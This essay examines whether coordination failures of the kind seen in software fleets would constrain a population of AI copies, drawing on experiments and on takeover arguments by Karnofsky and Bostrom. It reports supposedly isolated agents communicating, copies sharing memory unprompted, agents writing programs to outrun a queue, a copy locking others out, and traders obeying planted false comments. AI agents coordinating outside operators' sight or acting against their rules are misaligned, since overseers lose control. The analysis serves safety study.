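The personalities also had a large effect. When three agents shared a resource with room for one, groups of "optimists" overloaded it in 89% of rounds and "risk-averse" groups in 25%. By the researchers' measure, the actions of agents within these groups were almost uncorrelated. If so, the overload came mainly from agents requesting the resource too often, rather than from agents acting in unison. The result is still poor, because the agents could see the recent overloads and did not settle on a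 suitable rate of requests.

Yuan and colleagues had five copies share a pool of resources, such as fish in a lake. The pool regrew after each round unless the copies took too much, in which case it could run out for good. When the copies predicted one another's behavior, the pool lasted for only 32% of the twelve rounds on average. They expected the others to take a lot, so they hurried to take their own share first, like the players with "reverberant doubt" in Hofstadter's button game. When they made no predictions, the pool lasted for 26% of the rounds. When each copy instead calculated how much the group could safely take and divided it by the number of copies, the pool lasted for 85% of the rounds.

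Predicting other agents also takes more work in large groups. With 100 agents, one method tried to predict an average of 92 of the other 99. It lost 48% of its decisions because the responses were too long or the software could not read them. A method that predicted only six others lost 7%, but it had to guess what the rest would do.

Some group tasks require agents to contribute different amounts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a game in which each agent guesses a whole number and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents always guess the same number as one another, their total is always a multiple of ten. When the target is 204, they can only swing between 200, which is too low, and 210, which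 is too high.

Groups of GPT-4.1 agents often solved the task, but each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. By that estimate, the odds for a group of 15 are little more than a third of those for a group of three. A higher temperature improved the odds. Giving the agents different personas made them behave differently from one another, but they took up complementary roles only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do. Thinking about the others may therefore help once something else has made the agents different.

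### Mistakes in common

Copies can also fail together because they make the same mistake. In longer runs of the shared-pool game, even copies that divided the safe harvest sometimes destroyed the pool. In one scenario, half of the runs had ended by round 12. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents normally took almost exactly the half of the pool that would grow back, but then in a single round took nearly all of it because they divided the whole pool among themselves instead of the safe half.

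One agent could not have emptied the pool alone. With a pool of 100 units and five agents, each should take 10. If one agent mistakenly takes 20, the pool still has 40 units left and can regrow. It empties only if almost all the agents make the same error in the same round. Their prompts were nearly identical and they saw the same pool, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others. This is a common-mode failure, although the defect is an occasional error in reasoning rather than a faulty line of code.

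Using different models should make shared mistakes less common, but it may not remove them. Yuan and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 as evidence that even different language models behave much alike. These include work by Kim and colleagues on correlated errors and by Goel and colleagues on similarity between models.

In their own experiments, pairing two different models sometimes improved coordination. Pairs that used prediction succeeded 71% of the time when both agents were Qwen3.5-35B, 78% when both were Gemma-4-26B, and 84% when there was one of each. But pairing the larger Qwen model with a weaker one from the same family gave only 66%. These figures measure success at dividing and sharing targets, not how often two models would make the same factual or programming error.

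### Falling into step

Copies of a language model can synchronize because of how software describes their surroundings to them, whereas the routers that Floyd and Jacobson studied synchronized because each one's workload delayed its timer. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 copies of a model at different points on a circle. At each step, each copy read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, stay or move back. The copies had no goal, no memory of earlier steps and no instruction to line up with each other.

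The researchers started each population from the same six arrangements and changed only the description of the pattern. One version summarized it in six numbers. The other two listed the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, with one labeling each section by its center and the other by its boundaries. The table shows how many of the six runs ended with the agents closely aligned.

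| Model and size of move | Six numbers | Sections labeled by center | Sections labeled by boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, smaller moves | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT, larger moves | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, smaller moves | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude, larger moves | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The description that made every GPT population synchronize never had that effect on Claude populations. An engineer therefore could not use tests on one model to determine which description would be safe for another.

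The six numbers contain less information than the full list, which might explain part of the difference. But GPT also responded differently to the two lists, which contained the same information, when the researchers showed it identical arrangements. Its responses also changed when they put the same six numbers in a table or added irrelevant text. Ezaki and colleagues tested the table and the added text only on fixed arrangements, so they don't know whether layout alone could make a whole population synchronize. They also cannot fully explain the reversal between GPT and Claude.

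The agents in this experiment had no goal, so synchrony neither helped nor hurt them. In a fleet, synchrony would matter if the agents shared a limited resource. Changing the format of a status report might then have an effect like removing jitter, even though every agent still ran the same model with the same instructions.

### Coordination that nobody requested

Copies sometimes coordinate without their operators asking for it or expecting it. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple way this can happen.

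In one experiment, four copies of a model received short arithmetic tasks. Two of the copies each had half of one calculation. For example, one had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither was given the other's number. Each copy could save notes in what its prompt described as storage for its own workspace, but all four used the same storage. No prompt mentioned other agents.

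The table shows how often at least one copy read a note that another had written, and how often both copies in the pair reported the correct product. The totals differ because the researchers ran some models more often and excluded runs with technical failures.

| Model | Read another copy's note | Both answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
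| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models at the bottom of the table rarely or never saved their half of the calculation, so their partners had nothing to find. These models could still use saved numbers when there were any. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the storage beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved the task in all 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 48. In a further test with GPT-6 Astra, giving each copy separate storage reduced successful runs from 49 to zero, because the copies had no other way to get the missing number.

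For GPT-6 Astra, success also depended on an ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, a copy read another's note in only one of 50 runs. Every copy looked at the storage at the start, when it was still empty. With the instruction, 99 of 100 copies in the pairs looked again after their partner had written something, and without it none did. The delayed Enactor in AWS's October 2025 outage similarly relied on an outdated check.

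A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got broadly similar results with the original prompts. Coordination was less common with new prompts. GPT-6 Astra copies still read each other's notes in 41 of 50 runs, but both answers were correct in only 13. The experiment also leaves open whether any copy meant to help another, because a copy would write the same note whether it was saving a result for its own later use or leaving a message for a partner.

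Shared storage also let copies interfere with each other, because they tended to choose the same names for their notes. In one run, the two copies with unrelated tasks each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved the answer as "eighth_term", so the second note replaced the first. When the first copy read its note back, it found 77 instead of 52, noticed the mistake and submitted the correct answer.

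GPT-5 nano often had this problem in the version with new prompts. Its copies used names such as "calc" and "temp", and in 61 of the 76 cases where one copy read another's note, the copy reading it had earlier saved its own note under the same name. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent a separate set of names and keeping a log of what the agents write. Separate names prevent these collisions, but an agent can still read the others' notes unless the software restricts access.

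## Whether such failures would constrain a population of AI copies

Some arguments about the dangers of AI depend on very large numbers of copies working together. Holden Karnofsky has argued, for example, that AI systems with only human-level skills could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, objects that this assumes the copies can coordinate fluidly. The history of software fleets gives a reason to question that assumption:

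1. Fleets of identical software fail collectively although no component is malicious.
2. The causes are shared resources, delay, feedback and shared defects, rather than human weaknesses such as fatigue or ambition.
3. A population of AI copies would have shared resources, delay, feedback and shared defects too.
4. Greater intelligence would not remove these causes.
5. A population of AI copies would therefore face friction.

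The conclusion is only that the copies would face some friction, which is hard to deny. Whether it would constrain them depends on how large it is and how much their rivals face.

Few writers seem to have applied lessons from cloud outages directly to AI populations. The closest example is SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at Cisco, which sells the kind of monitoring he recommends. He imagines an outage that begins when a database slows down. One AI agent doubles its capacity, another sees unused capacity and starts merging databases to save money, and a third sends more traffic through them. Two minutes later the database is down, although each agent did its job correctly. Vaccaro compares this with real outages in 2025 at AWS, Azure and Cloudflare. But his agents have different jobs, so he is not writing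 about copies.

### How much of the trouble was human

The feedback loops behind outages, such as a queue that stays full of expired requests, don't depend on human weaknesses like fatigue. But people wrote the defective code, chose the timeouts and made many of the mistakes that set off the outages. Copies that wrote and checked their own software might make fewer such errors, which would make outages rarer but wouldn't remove the feedback loops.

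Programs written by AI also share defects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote using 23 models. Like Knight and Leveson, they found substantial common-mode failure. Copies of a single model would presumably share more mistakes than 23 different models do.

Operators also leave systems vulnerable because spare capacity is expensive, and that reason would apply at least as strongly to AI copies. An operator can make enough copies to fill all the available hardware, so each machine kept idle in reserve means one fewer worker.

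### Today's AI systems

AI services already fail in some of the same ways as other cloud services. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests software that switches to a second AI provider when the first one fails. In one test, 100 requests switched at once to a provider with a strict limit, such as 15 requests a minute. Clients retried every rejected request after exactly two seconds, a rate at which 85 waiting clients send 2,550 requests a minute. The software relaying the requests crashed, and the second provider became unavailable. The remedy was to add jitter, which randomly varies how long each client waits before retrying. *FailureAtlas* (2026) lists the same failure in a catalog of problems with AI services, but its evidence comes from the same tests.

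No model chose that retry rule, so the case shows only that AI copies would run on fragile infrastructure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a better test of the copies themselves. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is worse than most retry storms, in which clients follow a limit that an engineer has set.

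Copies also make the same choice when nothing requires it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of a shared project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This habit caused problems when copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Anthropic reports that each copy ran into the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

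The agents in these experiments had nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ, though still less than people would in the same situation.

### The advantages of being a copy

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case that copies would coordinate well. In the list of advantages reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he notes that large human groups almost never fully share a purpose. He argues that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the resulting problems. Copies could also swap memories, so each of a billion copies would know everything any of them had learned in the previous hour.

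Bostrom's claim that copies would avoid problems caused by conflicting purposes is compatible with the argument from software fleets, because the web servers in a retry storm have no conflicting purposes in the human sense. But his definition of a copy clan includes a common goal, which identical weights don't guarantee. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different language. With older models, most runs ended with one copy locking the others out or with no settlement. Copies of the newer Mythos 5 also came into conflict, but they agreed to a truce in 98% of runs.

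Sharing memories would reduce misunderstandings but put a load on a shared resource. If each of a billion copies learned only a kilobyte of new information an hour, every copy would have to take in a terabyte an hour to keep up with the rest. A central summary would be much smaller but would leave out details. With hourly updates, copies would also act on information up to an hour old, and if they all updated at the same time they would form a thundering herd.

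In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose managers are all copies of one AI chief executive. They would have no private interests to pursue at the firm's expense, and a central version would absorb what they learned. Since they could exchange internal representations instead of words, he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel puts only 25% confidence in the overall picture.

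If he is right, such firms would avoid much of the friction from office politics and slow training. But their uniformity could also spread a misjudgment by the central version to every department as quickly as Cloudflare's oversized file reached every machine.

Patel also expects the copies to specialize, which could make them less compatible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a simulation in which two AI drivers had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Two unspecialized models failed in 2 of 40 trials. After the researchers trained one on American rules and the other on Indian rules, the pair failed in 31 of 40, because one yielded to the right and the other to the left. Specialists could avoid this by agreeing on a rule beforehand, but only if they knew that their habits differed.

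### What greater intelligence would change

The claim that intelligence would not help is the weakest step in the argument. Capable copies could notice a feedback loop and stop retrying. They could also divide up the work in advance and keep some capacity in reserve. Engineers already do this for software, so copies with the same skills should be able to do it too.

Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures among agents with the same goal to become less common as AI improves, except when agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources. Anthropic's results partly support this. The company had swarms of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Copies of older models often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Two newer models avoided this mainly by keeping to separate files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, worked on shared files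 and still got most of its changes accepted.

Mythos 5 also did much better than earlier models in a test of whether copies could combine what they knew. Each group of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only individual copies knew favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for the other models. A single copy that had all the facts was right almost every time. Greater intelligence therefore removed most, but not all, of the loss in accuracy from dividing the information.

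Assigning work also helps. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks to teams of up to five copies. Teams that divided the tasks themselves had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks were assigned. But the teams with assigned tasks waited longer for their slowest members, a median of 2.64 seconds per round compared with 1.42, because no other copy could take over their work. For the compiler project, InfoQ (2026) reports that the researcher in charge, Nicholas Carlini, gave agents separate work when they were likely to hit the same bug. A capable copy could presumably have made that decision too.

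Better reasoning can shorten an outage only by the time that people spend working out what to do. The earlier outages give a rough idea of how much that is:

| Outage | Time spent finding the cause or a remedy | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Kinesis, November 2020 | 4 h 24 min | 17 h 8 min from the first alarms |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 3 min | 4 h 25 min from the first alerts |
| AWS server leases, October 2025 | 1 h 49 min | 3 h 3 min |

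Understanding the cause immediately would have shortened the lease failure by 60%, the Kinesis outage by a quarter and the OpenAI outage hardly at all. Most of the Kinesis outage was spent restarting servers slowly enough not to overload them, and OpenAI's engineers knew what to do but couldn't reach the machines. Understanding a failure is therefore not always enough to end it. Smarter engineers might still have found faster repairs or prevented all three outages, so these figures are not an upper limit on what intelligence could achieve.

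### Smarter models that make the same mistake

Greater intelligence could also worsen failures that arise when models make similar decisions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven language models make trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They compared the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value could not explain. The more capable a pair of models was on general tests, the more closely these parts agreed, whether or not the same company had made both models.

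Such agreement limits how much a group can gain from its size. If N agents' decisions each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Part of the variance shrinks as the group grows, but the rest doesn't. The researchers estimated that the variance was 0.021 for one model and that the part that doesn't shrink was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance only by about half.

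In a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced ones that traded at random, as long as the traders' information was correct. When every AI trader read comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high, replacing random traders with AI traders made prices less accurate. Pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AIs.

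The evidence that capability causes the correlation is limited. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. The false comments also contained instructions to use the lower value, so some of the traders' errors may reflect obedience more than poor reasoning. A more capable model might learn to distrust such comments. If it didn't, all its copies would probably be fooled at once, and having them check one another would help little. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agreement among copies can make a shared mistake look reliable.

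### Friction that does not come from people

Military writers have argued for decades about whether technology can eliminate friction. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, says it can't, and traces friction to three sources. People have physical and mental limits, which stress makes worse. Information is scattered across places and times, so nobody has all of it when they need it. And war is nonlinear, meaning tiny differences can grow into large, unpredictable ones.

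Only the first source is specifically human, and even there AI copies have limits of their own, such as how much text they can consider at once. The delayed Enactor at AWS is an example of the second. The MongoDB experiment, in which one extra second of disruption made the difference between recovery and collapse, resembles the third. But Watts also thought that the presence of people alone made friction impossible to eliminate, and that part of his case doesn't apply to AI copies. He was also writing about war, where an enemy tries to make everything harder, and a population of copies working in a data center may have no enemy. Gardner (2024) takes a more mixed view in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, writing that new technology appears to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others, and may add new ones.

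The sociologist Charles Perrow similarly argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that serious industrial accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding safety devices makes such systems more complex. Large fleets fit this description well, and a population of AI copies working faster than people can follow would probably fit it better.

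Inevitable accidents can still be rare. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, contrasts Perrow's theory with research on organizations that run dangerous technology very safely, including the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. These organizations study their failures closely and can centralize or decentralize authority as the situation requires. AI copies could adopt the same habits without having to train each new recruit in them.

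### Agents that change their own rules

The largest difference between cloud software and AI copies is that a web server follows its retry rule until an engineer changes it, while an AI agent can change its own rule. In the earlier example of a database stuck in a retry storm, an agent could recognize the pattern and wait a few minutes. If most copies did so, the queue would empty. The copies would then need to return at different times, but a copy that understood the problem would know that.

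The same freedom can create feedback loops that fixed rules would not. Watts describes how three researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, built a simple computer model of a battle. Each side calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces passes a threshold. With one side starting at 500 troops, the other could win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623. When reinforcements arrived on a fixed schedule, these reversals generally disappeared. The researchers cautioned against assuming that real battles behave this way, but the model shows that reasonable responses to events can make an outcome harder to predict.

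AI agents can also do much more than repeat a request. In Anthropic's queue experiment, they wrote new programs to get ahead of one another, which no web server would do. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. tianpan.co's *Agent Fleet Concurrency* (2026) recommends controlling how many agents may start work at once, since better prompts alone won't make a large fleet reliable.

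### How large the effect might be

An outage of 14.5 hours, about as long as the one at AWS in October 2025, takes up 0.17% of a year. Losing this much time every year would barely reduce the total output of a population of copies.

The loss matters more if it comes at a decisive moment. Suppose there is one such outage a year, at a random time, and the copies have a critical period in which they can't afford to stop. The chance that the two overlap is approximately the sum of their lengths divided by the length of the year:

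| Critical period | Chance of an overlap |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.18% |
| 1 day | 0.44% |
| 1 week | 2.1% |
| 30 days | 8.4% |

These chances are small, and an overlap would often cause only a delay. But many outages start with a surge in load or a change to the system, and a decisive moment is likely to involve both. If an outage were ten times as likely to start on the critical day as on any other, the chance for that day would rise from 0.44% to about 2.9%. An opponent who knew about the weakness could raise it much further by causing a surge.

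Copies may lose far more time to everyday coordination problems than to outages. In tests by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams that divided their own work had a median speed of 0.88 times that of a single copy, so the extra copies usually slowed the work down. When tasks were assigned, the median was 1.36. These figures combine different team sizes and include tasks that left little room for parallel work. Newer models would probably do better.

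Some of the limit comes from the task, however well the copies cooperate. By a rule called Amdahl's law, if a share p of a job can be divided equally among s workers, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 95% of a job can be divided, even a million copies can't finish it more than 20 times as fast as one.

### Compared with human organizations

Amdahl's law applies to people too, so it gives humans no advantage over AI copies. Watts argues that friction decides wars only through the difference between the two sides, so a side with a lot of friction can still win if its opponent has more.

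On average, copies would probably have much less friction than people. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, whereas a copy that lost 14.5 hours to an outage could still work more than 8,700. A new copy needs no years of training. Copies can also work well together when the task divides easily. In a search for security flaws, 45 coordinating agents from Anthropic found 266, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. About half of the 266 were in places the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the areas both groups searched, they did about equally well for the computation they used, so coordination there neither hindered the search nor made it much more efficient.

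People's mistakes are more varied than those of AI copies, so they cancel out more often. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people each make an estimate with a typical error of 1 and a correlation of 0.01 between their errors, while 10,000 copies have a typical error of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the variance of an average, the people's average is typically off by 0.10 and the copies' average by 0.14. The group of copies does worse even though each copy is five times as accurate as a person. If the correlation between the copies' errors were 0.2, they would do slightly better than the people.

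A human organization is also unlikely to stop completely because of one bad instruction. Some people will not have read it, and others will ignore it or ask whether it is a mistake. This is part of what Clausewitz meant by friction, which usually slows organizations but can also keep an error from spreading. The advantage shrinks as people rely more on the same cloud services as the copies, because an outage that stops the copies will then stop much of the human organization too.
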